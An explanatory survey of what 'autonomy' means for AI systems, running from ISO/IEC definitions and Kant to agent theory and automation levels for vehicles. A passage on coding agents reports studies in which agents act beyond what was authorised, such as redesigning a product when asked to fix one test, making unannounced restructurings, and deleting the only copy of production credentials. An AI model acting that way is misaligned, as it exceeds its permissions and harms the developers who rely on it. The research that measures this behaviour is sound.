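# Autonomy as a property of AI systems: from working unsupervised to changing one's own goals

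## What "autonomous" can mean for a machine

In artificial intelligence and robotics, autonomy usually means that a system can do its work without a person stepping in. A driverless taxi is autonomous in this sense. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and philosophers use it for the more demanding ability to decide for oneself which goals or principles to follow. Engineers borrowed the word but mostly don't require a machine to have that ability before they call it autonomous.

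The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a common vocabulary for the field, ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). The standard still requires an autonomous system to be "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. A machine that merely runs by itself under specified conditions is "automated".

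Companies that sell such machines use "autonomous" differently. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, told California's utilities regulator that "fully autonomous vehicles" power its ride service and that nobody needs to sit in the driver's seat. Waymo also uses the phrase in its announcements of planned services in Madrid and Toronto. When the company began driverless operation in four more American cities in July 2026, Quartz (2026) also wrote of riders hailing "a fully autonomous vehicle". Neither Waymo nor Quartz meant that the cars choose their own purpose. bidt, a Bavarian institute for research on digital transformation, points out in its glossary entry *Autonomous systems* that the ISO/IEC wording contradicts several other definitions in which people set the goal beforehand.

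### Three meanings

Besides the meanings engineers and philosophers give it, "autonomous" has a third meaning, familiar from AI textbooks, that concerns learning.

The most common meaning is operational independence, which is carrying out a task that someone else has set, with no human intervention while the task runs. Fire alarms and airbags do this, but few people would call them autonomous. For this reason, bidt reserves the word for systems whose tasks are too complex for engineers to program a response to every situation in advance.

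*Integrations between Autonomous Systems and Modern Computing Techniques*, a review of engineering work, defines autonomy relative to a set of goals and a range of uncertain conditions. A system is autonomous for those goals and that range if it reaches the goals across the range without help. Different goals or a different range may change whether the system counts as autonomous. *Autonomy*, an explainer from the University of Queensland's law school, makes a similar point with aircraft. A simple autopilot holds course and altitude, so the aircraft is autonomous in flight but not in take-off or refuelling.

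Operational independence also comes in degrees. A vocabulary for new kinds of aviation from the British standards body BSI (2024) defines autonomy as a scale of human oversight and control. The Queensland lawyers offer two ways to measure it: how often the pilot has to act, and how general the pilot's instructions can be. "Fly from Melbourne to Brisbane" is a much more general instruction than a list of coordinates, altitudes and air speeds. A drone that needs an hour of detailed programming and then no attention for a week would score high on the first measure but low on the second.

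Autonomy can also mean that a system's behaviour comes from its own experience. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it perceives. Their example of learning is a vacuum cleaner that works out where and when dirt will appear. They contrast it with the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes in to check that all is well, and comes out to fetch the caterpillar. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and starts again, even after dozens of repetitions. The wasp works without an operator, but it cannot learn that its plan is failing. The vacuum cleaner can learn, but its designer still sets its task and decides what counts as a clean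 floor.

*Sources of Risk of AI Systems* rejects as a common misconception the idea that a machine gives itself a law by learning its own rules, because people choose the learning algorithm, the training data and the task. That seems right about the task. The paper also claims that people keep complete supervision over the process, which is harder to accept because, as bidt observes, developers do not always know what a trained system has learnt.

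Learning alone does not let a system choose its goal. A system has goal-setting autonomy if it can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside control. The philosopher Totschnig (2019), in *Fully autonomous AI*, finds the engineers' notion of autonomy "oddly weak" by comparison. A self-driving car is given the goal of getting from one place to another safely and efficiently, and the only open question is whether it can do so on real streets. His example of the stronger kind of autonomy is an agent that decides by itself to devote its efforts to attaining knowledge or realizing justice. A more everyday example would be a vacuum cleaner that stopped cleaning floors and began guarding the house without being told to. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same distinction, using "weak" autonomy for choosing the means to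 given goals and "strong" autonomy for defining the goals.

Some writers rank the three meanings on a single scale. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses one that Zeigler proposed in 1990, on which a system first achieves set objectives, then adapts to changes in its environment, and at the highest level develops its own objectives. The scale is useful but slightly misleading, because a machine could in principle have a higher level of autonomy without the lower ones. A robot that chose its own projects but needed someone to open every door for it would have a lot of goal-setting autonomy and very little operational independence.

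The reach of a ban on "fully autonomous AI" would depend on what the phrase means. The ban would cover Waymo's taxis and some weapons already in service if it referred to operational independence, but might cover nothing that exists if it referred to goal-setting autonomy. Published proposals for such limits already use different definitions. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is about systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. Adewumi and colleagues mean systems that can develop their own objectives and lack responsible human oversight. The two papers have nearly interchangeable titles, but laws based on them would cover different machines.

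### Tasks, goals and domains

A task, in ISO/IEC's vocabulary, is an action required to achieve a specific goal. Every task therefore presupposes a goal, and goals come in layers. A final goal is what a system pursues for its own sake; an instrumental goal is one it pursues only because it serves another. ("Pursues" here describes a pattern in behaviour and implies nothing about an inner life.)

Russell and Norvig's automated taxi, another example from *Intelligent Agents*, has goals at several layers. The designer supplies a measure of success: trips that are safe, fast, legal and comfortable, and as much profit as possible. The passenger types in a destination. The software then works out that it should move to the left lane. Moving left is an instrumental goal, and dropping it because a lorry is in the way is unremarkable. Reaching the destination is a final goal for the passenger, but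 for the company it is a means to a fare. So it is not very informative to say that a machine "changed its goal" without specifying which layer changed. Totschnig means the final goal, and most of the theorists he argues against hold that a rational machine would never change that one.

The intended domain of use is the range of tasks and conditions that a system's makers or deployers have in mind for it. A self-driving taxi that carried its passenger outside the area it was meant for would leave its domain without changing its goal. The term is loose beyond easy cases like this. ISO's *Terminology and concepts for domain engineering of AI systems*, a proposal for a new document with a first meeting planned for December 2024, lists "intended domain of use" beside "intended use", "context of use", "operating conditions" and several other terms. According to the proposal, the standards committee's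 documents sometimes use different terms for the same thing, and sometimes use a term without clearly defining it.

### Intervention, control and oversight

An intervention is an act in which somebody stops a system, overrides it or modifies what it is doing (*Keeping an Eye on AI*, 2026). Control is more continuous. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) describes it as monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output and correcting any mismatch. Oversight is watching a system's behaviour with the authority to correct or stop it, though an overseer may never have to use that authority. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines oversight as requiring an overseer who is ready and able to step in but is not a necessary link in each decision.

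An operator who steers a delivery robot with a joystick is controlling it. If the robot steers itself and the operator presses the stop button, that is an intervention. If the operator watches the screen without pressing the button, the robot is still under oversight. A long run without intervention therefore doesn't prove that a system ran without oversight. People often overlook this difference when they say that machines work "on their own".

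Control and oversight overlap. ISO/IEC's account of control includes monitoring, and its draft standard *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) describes oversight as human control and monitoring. Both have the same technical precondition, controllability, which is the property of a system that lets an outside agent intervene in its working. Under the ISO/IEC specification, a controllable system must be able to show its state to a controller and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. The controller can be a person or another external agent, so a separate safety program could fill the role.

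### Having a capability and using it

*AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, which is mainly about people, distinguishes two aspects of autonomy: the capacity for self-determination and its exercise. Someone who could leave a job but stays in it for forty years still has the capacity. The same distinction applies to machines. The ISO/IEC definition depends on what a system is capable of, so a machine could qualify as autonomous before it had changed anything.

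Autonomy can also depend on what a machine is permitted to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) measures autonomy by how far developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. By that measure, a highly capable agent has little autonomy if its developers make it stop for approval at every step. Observers see only what a machine does, so if it has never changed its goal, they cannot tell from that alone whether it is unable to or has never had the opportunity.

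### Four test cases

Definitions are easier to compare on fixed examples, and the details of the examples matter because the verdicts can hang on them.

A basic household thermostat set to 20 degrees measures the room's temperature, switches the heating on when the reading falls below the setting, and switches it off when the room is warm enough. It does not learn the household's habits. Adewumi and colleagues cite the thermostat as the usual example of a simple reflex agent, which follows predefined condition-action rules. The thermostat may run for years without attention, though anyone in the house can turn the dial or cut the power.

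The driverless taxi is a hypothetical example, but it resembles services like Waymo's, which operate only in particular cities. Its licence confines it to one city district, and it rejects any trip that would leave that district. A passenger enters a destination, and the software picks the route, the speed and when to change lanes, using driving skills that it learned in training and that stay fixed between updates. Nobody sits in the driver's seat. Staff in a control room can follow the car on a screen and order it to pull over, but they do not steer it.

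A loitering munition is an aircraft that circles over an area until it detects a target, then destroys it. The *MSL HARPY NG Brochure* (2025) from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) describes one such weapon, Harpy, as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". Because the brochure is sales material, it is better evidence of how IAI uses the word "autonomous" than of how well the weapon works. Harpy searches for enemy radars by their emissions, identifies them and attacks. According to IAI's website, its crew can launch it without knowing where the target is. It then patrols its assigned area and attacks any hostile radar that switches on nearby, according to *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*, from the trade publication Defense Update. People therefore choose the area, the launch time and the kind of target, but not the particular radar, and they do not need to guide the weapon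 after launch.

A coding agent is an AI agent, a system built on a language model that plans and takes actions over many steps towards a goal. Suppose a developer tells one to repair a single failing test, a small program that checks whether software behaves as it should. The agent has permission to edit every file in the project. It finds the fault, then starts reorganising the code around it, and soon it is redesigning the product with new features, new screens and a different underlying structure. The developer is not watching, though she could stop the agent at any time.

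Researchers have recorded less extreme versions of this. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a request to add one argument to part of astropy, an astronomy software library. An agent working alone solved it in 24 lines. When an AI reviewer and an AI critic discussed the plan, the resulting code was 32 lines long, removed an existing setting and added a new method, because the reviewer had asked "what if the user calls read() separately?" and the critic did not object. The longer version failed the hidden tests. Unannounced changes are also common. In *Agentic Refactoring* (2025), 36.6% of the restructurings that coding agents made were in commits (saved batches of changes) whose descriptions did not mention restructuring.

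*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest measurements, from about 7,500 runs of four agent products on 500 harmless tasks. The researchers counted a run as overeager if the agent took an action outside what the request authorised and thereby changed something or read sensitive data. In one task, Claude Code was asked to tidy a folder and deleted the only copy of a set of production credentials along with the rubbish. Three of the products overstepped in 5.4 to 27.7% of runs, depending on the underlying model. The fourth, OpenHands, which asks before continuing, did so in 0.2 to 4.5%. The rate for a single model, Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1 to 27.7% across products, so the permissions around a model greatly affect what it does. The wording of the prompt also matters, since on paired tasks Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what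 was allowed, but did so 17.1% of the time once the researchers removed that passage.

These figures concern authorisation and do not show whether any agent had changed its goal. The redesign in the test case leaves the same question open. The agent may have concluded that the test could not pass reliably without a new structure, in which case the redesign served the developer's task. It may have misread a narrow request as a broad one. Or it may have abandoned the test for a project of its own. The list of edited files could look the same in all three cases.

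## 1785 to 2000: from self-given law to software that generates its own goals

Immanuel Kant made autonomy a central idea of moral philosophy in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). By his standard, a coding agent that dropped its assignment for a project of its own would not be autonomous just because it had changed its goal.

### Kant's self-given law

Kant writes that everything in nature behaves according to laws, but only a rational being can act on its own conception of a law. He calls this ability a will. A stone falls without any idea of gravity, but a woman who keeps a promise because people ought to keep promises acts on a rule she has in mind. Kant calls such a rule a maxim. To test it, she asks whether she could will that everybody acted on it. Her will is autonomous, or a law to itself, when she follows a rule because it passes this test and not because following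 it will bring her something she wants.

Heteronomy is the opposite condition, in which the will takes its rule from an object of desire, such as money or a good name. Kant illustrates the difference with lying. One man tells the truth to protect his reputation, while another would tell it even if a lie could never embarrass him. They might act the same way for years, but the first man's will is heteronomous because his honesty depends on wanting other people's good opinion. Nobody is controlling him, whereas the ISO/IEC standard later used the word for operation under outside intervention, control or oversight.

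Kant's notion also differs from the everyday idea of deciding for oneself. He counts a person's own desires as outside influences on the will, and he thinks autonomous people can't choose what the law says, because reason leads everyone to the same law. Adewumi and colleagues, following the philosopher Paul Formosa, class this as a "substantive" theory, meaning that autonomy depends partly on which values a person acts from. On a "procedural" theory, acting on a desire that one wants to have is enough.

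To be autonomous in Kant's sense, a machine would have to represent its rules of action as rules, and not merely conform to them as a stone does. It would also have to work out whether every rational agent could act on the same rule, and the answer would have to be enough to make it act, even against any other goal or preference it had. Kant adds that a free will acts without outside causes determining it, and that rational beings have to regard themselves as free in this way whenever they act. This last condition is hard to apply to machines and also to people, whose bodies are as much a part of nature as any computer. Kant answers that people can look at themselves from two standpoints, as parts of nature and as free rational beings. No engineering test will settle whether a machine could take the second standpoint, and some present-day critics of the ISO/IEC definition object to that definition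 on Kantian grounds.

A machine could be autonomous in Kant's sense without ever changing its goal, if it kept its assigned task because it had judged the task to be right. If it abandoned the task because something else would bring more reward, it would have changed its goal but could not be autonomous in this sense.

### Whose goal is it?

The computer scientists who took up the word "autonomy" around 1990 kept the idea of self-direction and left out the moral law. Bernard Zeigler, a specialist in computer simulation, proposed three levels of autonomy in 1990 as part of an architecture for intelligent control. Adewumi and colleagues later adopted this scale. A Mars rover at the first level would drive to a rock that mission control had picked. At the second level, it would still reach the rock after a dust storm had buried the planned route. At the third, it would develop its own objectives,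 so it could leave the rock and study a crater that nobody had mentioned.

The third level is harder to recognise than it looks. If mission control had asked the rover for interesting geology, the crater would only be a means to that end. In *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991) avoid this problem by counting only top-level goals, which are roughly final goals. A chess computer constantly produces subgoals, but they say it has a "one-track mind" because it can only play chess. On their account, an autonomous system has several top-level goals and chooses which to pursue.

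Covrigaru and Lindsay say some of those goals should also be homeostatic, meaning that they are never finished for good. They compare a child whose mother asks him to wash the dishes with a maid told to make sure there are always clean dishes in the cupboard. The child is done when the sink is empty, but the maid has to wash more dishes whenever the clean ones run low. Covrigaru and Lindsay treat autonomy as a matter of degree, and as partly "in the eye of the beholder".

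Cristiano Castelfranchi, an Italian cognitive scientist, thought that the question "is it autonomous?" was incomplete. His paper *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995) treats autonomy as a relation, and his lecture slides *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011) specify that X is autonomous from Y for a particular goal or action in a particular context. The driverless taxi in the first section is autonomous from its passenger in choosing the route, but not in choosing the destination. It is not autonomous from its operating company in choosing the district it may drive in. Castelfranchi also separates executive autonomy, which concerns how an agent carries out a goal, from motivational autonomy, which requires the agent to have its own goals. These correspond roughly to operational independence and goal-setting autonomy.

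Castelfranchi argued in 1995 that an agent can do things for other people and keep its motivational autonomy through "self-interested goal adoption", meaning that it takes on someone else's goal only when doing so serves a goal it already has. His slides use Adam Smith's butcher, brewer and baker. The baker wants me to have bread because he wants my money, and only for as long as he believes that I want bread. My request therefore affects what he does only through his own goals, whereas someone who turns a thermostat's dial changes its setting directly.

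Castelfranchi's "double filter" against influence protects the agent's beliefs as well as its goals. According to a principle he names after Pascal, promises and threats can change what people do but not what they believe. For example, a robber who forces the baker to hand over a loaf can't make him believe that it is stale.

Taken strictly, the rule about self-interest seems too narrow, since someone who helps a stranger for nothing would fail it. The 2011 slides relax the rule by allowing that people occasionally adopt another's goal for its own sake, and they state that "self-motivated" does not mean "selfish". The agent must still have some motive of its own for adopting the goal, so a machine that executes whatever anyone types into it does not qualify.

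### Objects, agents and autonomous agents

The British computer scientists Luck and d'Inverno gave the most exact version of the idea in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (1995). They complained that researchers used "agent" and "autonomous agent" interchangeably, and set out to distinguish the two in Z, a notation based on set theory for specifying software.

They first define an attribute as a perceivable feature of the world and an action as an event that changes the state of the environment. A goal is a state of affairs to bring about, represented as a set of attributes. A motivation is a desire or preference that can lead to new goals, but it is not itself a describable state of the environment. Greed, for example, does not specify anything to be done, but it may give rise to the goal of robbing a bank.

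*Autonomy: Variable and Generative* (Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, 2003), a later and simpler presentation, describes every entity with four sets, which hold its attributes, possible actions, goals and motivations. An entity's tier depends on which of these sets are not empty. The robot in the table comes from the 1995 paper.

| Tier | Condition | The robot |
|---|---|---|
| Object | It has attributes and can perform actions | Large, blue and without power, it can still hold things down |
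| Agent | It is an object with at least one goal | It has power, and it rivets a panel onto a hull |
| Autonomous agent | It is an agent with at least one motivation | It generates goals from "achievement", "hunger" and "self-preservation" |

Each tier adds a condition to the one before, so every autonomous agent is an agent and every agent is an object. If the robot has power but no goal, it can at best move about at random, and it remains only an object. The goal may be implicit in how engineers built the robot rather than written in its software.

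The middle tier is broad. A coffee cup is an agent while it holds my coffee, because it serves my goal, and it becomes an object again when nobody is using it. Luck and d'Inverno imagine a waiter looking at a half-full cup of lemon tea. He will leave it if he thinks it is a customer's agent and clear it away if he thinks it is an object. The cup cannot reach the third tier because it cannot generate a goal.

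The robot can generate its own goals. Luck and d'Inverno define its achievement motivation in terms of fitting tyres to cars, hunger in terms of maintaining power, and self-preservation in terms of avoiding breakdowns. The 2003 paper shows how such motivations could compete. It represents each one by its kind, its strength, and whether that strength is fixed or variable. Suppose that achievement has a fixed strength of 5, that hunger rises from 0 as the battery drains, and that the strongest motivation takes control. The robot generates tyre-fitting goals until hunger passes 5. It then replaces them with the goal of recharging, and returns to the tyres once hunger has fallen. If it is about to overheat, self-preservation can generate the goal of pausing.

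The two upper tiers differ in whether an agent can change its goals. In the Z specification, an ordinary agent's goals stay the same through all its interactions with the world, and an object that acquires different goals counts as a new agent. An autonomous agent can replace its goals and remain the same agent.

"Generate" overstates what the framework does, however. In the 2003 version, an autonomous agent retrieves its goals from a store of known goals, choosing those that best serve its motivations. The robot could not come up with a goal that was missing from the store. For Covrigaru and Lindsay, choosing among existing goals is enough, but most people would expect much more of a machine that sets its own goals.

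Kugele, Petrovska and Gerostathopoulos complain instead, in *Towards a Taxonomy of Autonomous Systems*, that the hierarchy omits the user entirely. This omission matters for oversight, because the tyre-fitting robot would stay in the third tier even if a supervisor stood beside it all day with a stop button. Their own scheme classifies systems by how often they need input from their users, but even its "fully autonomous" systems may get their initial goals from people, and so could belong to Luck and d'Inverno's second tier.

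Kant would object instead that Luck and d'Inverno count someone who robs a bank out of greed as an autonomous agent. He would consider the robber a clear case of heteronomy.

### Learning without setting goals

Russell and Norvig's textbook, first published in 1995, instead uses a learning criterion, under which a system is less autonomous the more it relies on its designer's prior knowledge. This criterion has had the wider influence on policy. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed works on governing AI agents and found that many relied on it. Engineers often draw a similar line. According to Bächle's *The age of machine autonomy?*, they call a system automated if it follows detailed rules that people wrote in advance, and autonomous if it finds patterns in unfamiliar data and adapts to situations nobody planned for step by step.

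A system can learn a great deal without setting its own goals. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s, learned by playing against itself. The first version started with a description of the board and no knowledge of strategy. Later versions, which also had some hand-made features, came close to the best human players, and experts changed some of their opening moves after studying its play. Most of its skill came from its own experience, so it scores well on the learning criterion. But like the chess computer, it had only one goal, winning its game, and Tesauro had chosen that goal.

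The tyre-fitting robot is the reverse case. Its engineers could write every rule by hand, including the rule that compares hunger with achievement, and it would still switch between goals without anyone telling it to. It would learn nothing from years on the production line. So neither the ability to learn nor the ability to set goals implies the other, and a regulator who tested a machine for learning would not find out whether it could set its own goals.

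### Are built-in motivations the system's own?

Luck and d'Inverno introduced motivations to stop a regress. The cup gets its goal from me. If I got mine from someone else, and she got hers from a third person, the chain would have to end with an agent whose goals came from within. Motivations are supposed to supply those goals. But somebody also wrote the robot's motivations, so a critic can say that the designer indirectly chose the tyre-fitting goal. Luck and d'Inverno are open to this objection because another of their papers, *Autonomy: A Nice Idea in Theory*, denies that most robots are autonomous because they are not independent of their designers' control.

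Covrigaru and Lindsay concede the factual part. A deterministic machine, they say, can get new goals only from outside or as subgoals of existing ones, so its initial structure determines in one way or another every goal it will ever have. Kant had raised a similar difficulty about people in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). If earlier causes have fixed the inner states that move us, our freedom is no better than that of a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that turns by itself once someone winds it up.

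The best reply is that people do not choose their capacity for hunger or curiosity either. These capacities come from evolution and upbringing, but a woman who leaves work early because she is hungry still makes her own decision to go and eat. Castelfranchi's slides put evolved and engineered motives under one heading, "inborn/given". Bächle adds that human autonomy depends on language, bodies and social rules that no individual invented. If an outside origin disqualified a motive, no person would be autonomous. Covrigaru and Lindsay therefore separate a system's own goals from new goals. Someone who decides between watching television and going to the cinema makes an autonomous choice even though both options already existed.

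Unlike evolution, a manufacturer has a purpose in giving the robot its motivations, which is to get tyres fitted. This difference seems to matter mainly because manufacturers usually keep their power over the machine. Covrigaru and Lindsay include "freedom from programming" among the marks of autonomy, meaning that once the system exists, others can influence its structure only through its senses. They can teach it but cannot rewrite it. A robot whose maker can change its hunger setting has a weaker claim to its goals than one whose settings nobody can change directly, even if both left the factory with identical software.

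The reply therefore counts against the claim that a designed origin is disqualifying in itself. It is a weaker defence of the tyre-fitting robot. Luck and d'Inverno say that a motivation is not a describable state of the environment, but this robot's "hunger" just means keeping the battery charged, which is such a state. Covrigaru and Lindsay would call it a homeostatic goal. "Achievement" just means fitting tyres. The robot is choosing among three goals that its makers wrote for it. A machine with a general curiosity, whose projects its makers could not have listed in advance, would have a much better claim to goals of its own. Even that machine would not satisfy Kant, for whom curiosity is just another inclination. He thought that people escape the turnspit's condition only because reason can move them independently of their inclinations.

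### The four test cases

All four systems from the first section are at least agents in Luck and d'Inverno's sense while people are using them. The table shows how each does on the two criteria that separate autonomous systems from the rest.

| System | Generates its own goals | Relies on learning more than on its designer's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No |
| Driverless taxi | No | Largely, if training counts |
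| Loitering munition | No | Apparently not |
| Coding agent | Depends on why it redesigned the product | Largely, if training counts |

The thermostat's target of 20 degrees is a goal and not a motivation, because it is a describable state, and it comes from whoever set the dial. Covrigaru and Lindsay count homeostatic goals like this one in favour of autonomy, but the thermostat has no other goal to choose and does not learn.

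The taxi gets its destination from the passenger and its district from its licence. Changing lanes is a subgoal. When it rejects a trip outside the district, it applies a restriction set by people, unlike Castelfranchi's baker, who could turn down an order because it did not pay. It would be harder to say that the taxi has no goals of its own if the company added a routine that sent it to recharge whenever its battery ran low, since that would closely resemble the robot's hunger. Whether the taxi meets the learning criterion depends on the period considered. Its software learned to drive from data, which counts strongly in its favour, but its skills stay fixed between updates, so a taxi that meets an unfamiliar junction on Monday will be no better at it on Tuesday.

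The loitering munition selects a particular radar, which may be the most consequential choice any of the four systems makes. But its crew gave it the goal of destroying radars of a certain kind in a certain area. Nothing in the test case, from the search to the attack, requires the weapon to learn. It therefore fails both criteria, although its manufacturer calls it fully autonomous. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe warn that meeting the first criterion, by generating its own goals, could make a system very dangerous in the control of tanks or missiles.

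The coding agent's tier depends on why it redesigned the product. If the redesign was a necessary repair or a misreading of the request, the agent was still pursuing what it took to be the developer's goal, and it belongs in the second tier. It might reach the third tier only if it had set the test aside for a project of its own, and Luck and d'Inverno would then want to know which motivation produced that project, perhaps a preference for tidy code that the model had picked up in training. Under the learning criterion, the agent would count as highly autonomous in all three cases, because the model acquired nearly all its skill from training data and adjusts its work to the files and test results it reads. It would count as highly autonomous even if it had only repaired the one failing test.

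## 1978 to 2021: levels of automation, and why car engineers dropped the word

While computer scientists argued about where a machine's goals come from, engineers who built submersibles, drones and cars had to decide which parts of a job to give the machine and which to leave to its operator. They drew up scales to describe the split. On most of these scales, a machine ranks higher the less it relies on people, but nobody expected even the highest-ranked machine to choose its own goals.

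### From ten levels to four functions

The best-known early scale came from work on underwater robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control vehicles that search the seabed and recover objects from it. Divers were reaching depths where the work became too dangerous, and engineers did not yet know how to build a robot that could do unfamiliar jobs alone. The compromise was supervisory control, in which a person gives a computer a task, watches, and steps in when necessary.

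Sheridan's laboratory was developing a mechanical arm that could take a nut off a bolt. When the operator pressed a button, the arm gave the nut half a turn and pulled. If it met resistance, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm turned it again. Once the nut came free, the arm put it in a box and returned control to the operator, who could also take over earlier by pulling on the control stick.

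Sheridan and Verplank distinguished ten ways of dividing such work.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, until the person has made every decision and hands over the job to be carried out |
| 2 | Helps to work out the options |
| 3 | Helps to work out the options and suggests one |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
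| 6 | Selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports what it did |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if asked |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports if it decides that the person should know |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job, does it, and reports if it decides that the person should know |

The most important step is from level 5, where the machine acts only if the operator approves, to level 6, where it acts unless the operator stops it and so can go ahead while the operator is away. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the operator is told afterwards. At level 10 the computer decides whether to do the job at all, but it need not set its own goals. A cellar pump that switches itself on when the water rises meets this description, even though somebody else chose its job.

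A single number is not very informative about a machine that does several kinds of work. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore gave separate levels to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. They wanted to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far, because automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it.

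A system that watches for forest fires scores high on acquiring information, because its cameras scan the hills day and night without anyone pointing them. It also scores high on analysis, because its software picks out smoke and predicts where the fire will be in an hour. But it scores at the bottom for decisions and action, because it recommends nothing, and a duty officer decides whether to send a crew and phones them herself. A basic dishwasher is nearly the reverse. Somebody looks at the dishes, picks a programme and presses the button, and the machine does all the washing. An average would place both machines somewhere in the middle, although they leave people with different jobs.

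Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo applied the model to soldiers who each look after several robotic vehicles. They recommended a high level of automation for acquiring and analysing information, and treated decisions separately. This seems sensible, because a soldier can still reject a bad analysis before anything happens. But although each of the four functions has its own score, one can affect another. If the fire-watching software always highlights one hill, the duty officer may stop looking at the others, and the software will have made part of her decision.

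### Goals "as assigned"

A scale for drones and ground robots also had to cover the difficulty of the work. NIST, the US standards institute, began developing one in 2003 with government laboratories, military users and their contractors, and published it as the *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007). ALFUS defines autonomy as an unmanned system's own ability to sense, perceive, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act to achieve its goals "as assigned by its human operator(s)". Because this definition assumes that the operator assigns the goals, ALFUS measures operational independence and leaves out goal-setting autonomy.

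The framework has three axes. Human independence is how little the system relies on people. Mission complexity includes planning, awareness of the situation and collaboration with others. Environmental complexity is how difficult the surroundings are.

A robot mower that needs no help on a flat, fenced lawn would score high on human independence and low on the other two axes. A rescue robot that crawls through a collapsed building and calls its operator every few minutes would score lower on independence, but most people would consider it more capable. The working group later renamed "levels of autonomy" to "contextual autonomous capability", which makes clear that a score applies to a particular mission in a particular place. NIST acknowledges that the axes overlap. Rubble, for instance, makes both the surroundings and the search more complex. The companion volume of definitions, NIST's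 *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), extended the vocabulary to search and rescue and to manufacturing.

Some engineers reject the idea of levels. Newman (2021), in *Coming to Terms*, a column for a helicopter industry magazine, names ALFUS among the scales he considers unsound. In his view "autonomous" is binary, because a person or machine either performs a task autonomously or is supervised. That may be true of a single task at a single moment, but an aircraft performs many tasks, and one that flies unsupervised for nine hours out of ten differs usefully from one that does so for ten minutes. His test also makes autonomy depend on oversight, so a drone would fail it if a supervisor watched all day without touching the controls.

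### Self-sufficient or self-directed

Jeffrey Bradshaw, a computer scientist at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, and his colleagues argued more broadly against levels of automation in their 2013 article *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. They say the word "autonomy" covers two separate properties, self-sufficiency (a machine's ability to take care of itself) and self-directedness (its freedom from outside control).

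A planetary rover that can avoid rocks by itself, but whose operators approve every metre of its path, has more self-sufficiency than self-directedness. Its operators are wasting some of its ability. A delivery robot that may go anywhere in a city but cannot recognise a kerb has more self-directedness than self-sufficiency, and its owners have trusted it too much. Neither robot is clearly "more autonomous" than the other. Self-directedness is also broader than goal-setting autonomy, since it includes a machine's freedom to choose its path even when it cannot choose its purpose.

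Bradshaw and his colleagues object to ranking machines on a single scale for several reasons. Machines perform different functions, and a single number hides those differences. The levels are not reliably ordered, because a machine at a higher level may do the job worse. The right level also depends on what the machine is doing and where. Finally, a scale can lead designers to think of progress as removing people one step at a time, when many jobs go better if people and machines keep helping each other.

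The four-function model resolves the first of these objections, and the axes of ALFUS partly resolve the third. The last is the hardest to resolve for anyone who numbers levels from zero upwards, since readers will assume that higher is better even when told otherwise. Still, numbered levels can serve the more modest purpose of telling people what they have to do while the machine is running, and car engineers needed them for exactly this.

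### Six levels for cars

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016, sorts driving features into six levels. SAE, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, wrote the current edition jointly with ISO. The levels depend on who performs the "dynamic driving task", which includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing where or when to travel.

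The levels also depend on the operational design domain, the conditions in which the manufacturer designed a feature to work, such as types of road, areas, weather, speeds and times of day. One of SAE's examples is a lorry that collects parts from a sea port and takes them to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day and only on certain roads. The table shows who has to act when a vehicle reaches the edge of its domain.

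| Level | What the system does | Who takes over at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no driving automation | At most gives warnings or brief emergency help | Nobody, because the driver is driving all along |
| 1: driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | The driver, who is already watching the road |
| 2: partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | The driver, who is already watching the road |
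| 3: conditional driving automation | Performs the whole driving task | A person who has to be ready when the car asks |
| 4: high driving automation | Performs the whole driving task | The system, which stops the car safely unless a person chooses to drive |
| 5: full driving automation | Performs the whole driving task wherever a typical skilled driver could | Nobody, because the domain has no edge |

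The difference between levels 3 and 4 matters most to the person in the driving seat. At level 3 she can stop watching the road, but she must take over when the car signals her to, and the car will keep driving for at least several seconds while she gets ready. At level 4 she is a passenger and can go to sleep. If she falls asleep in a level 3 car, the car is still level 3, and she is failing to stay ready to take over.

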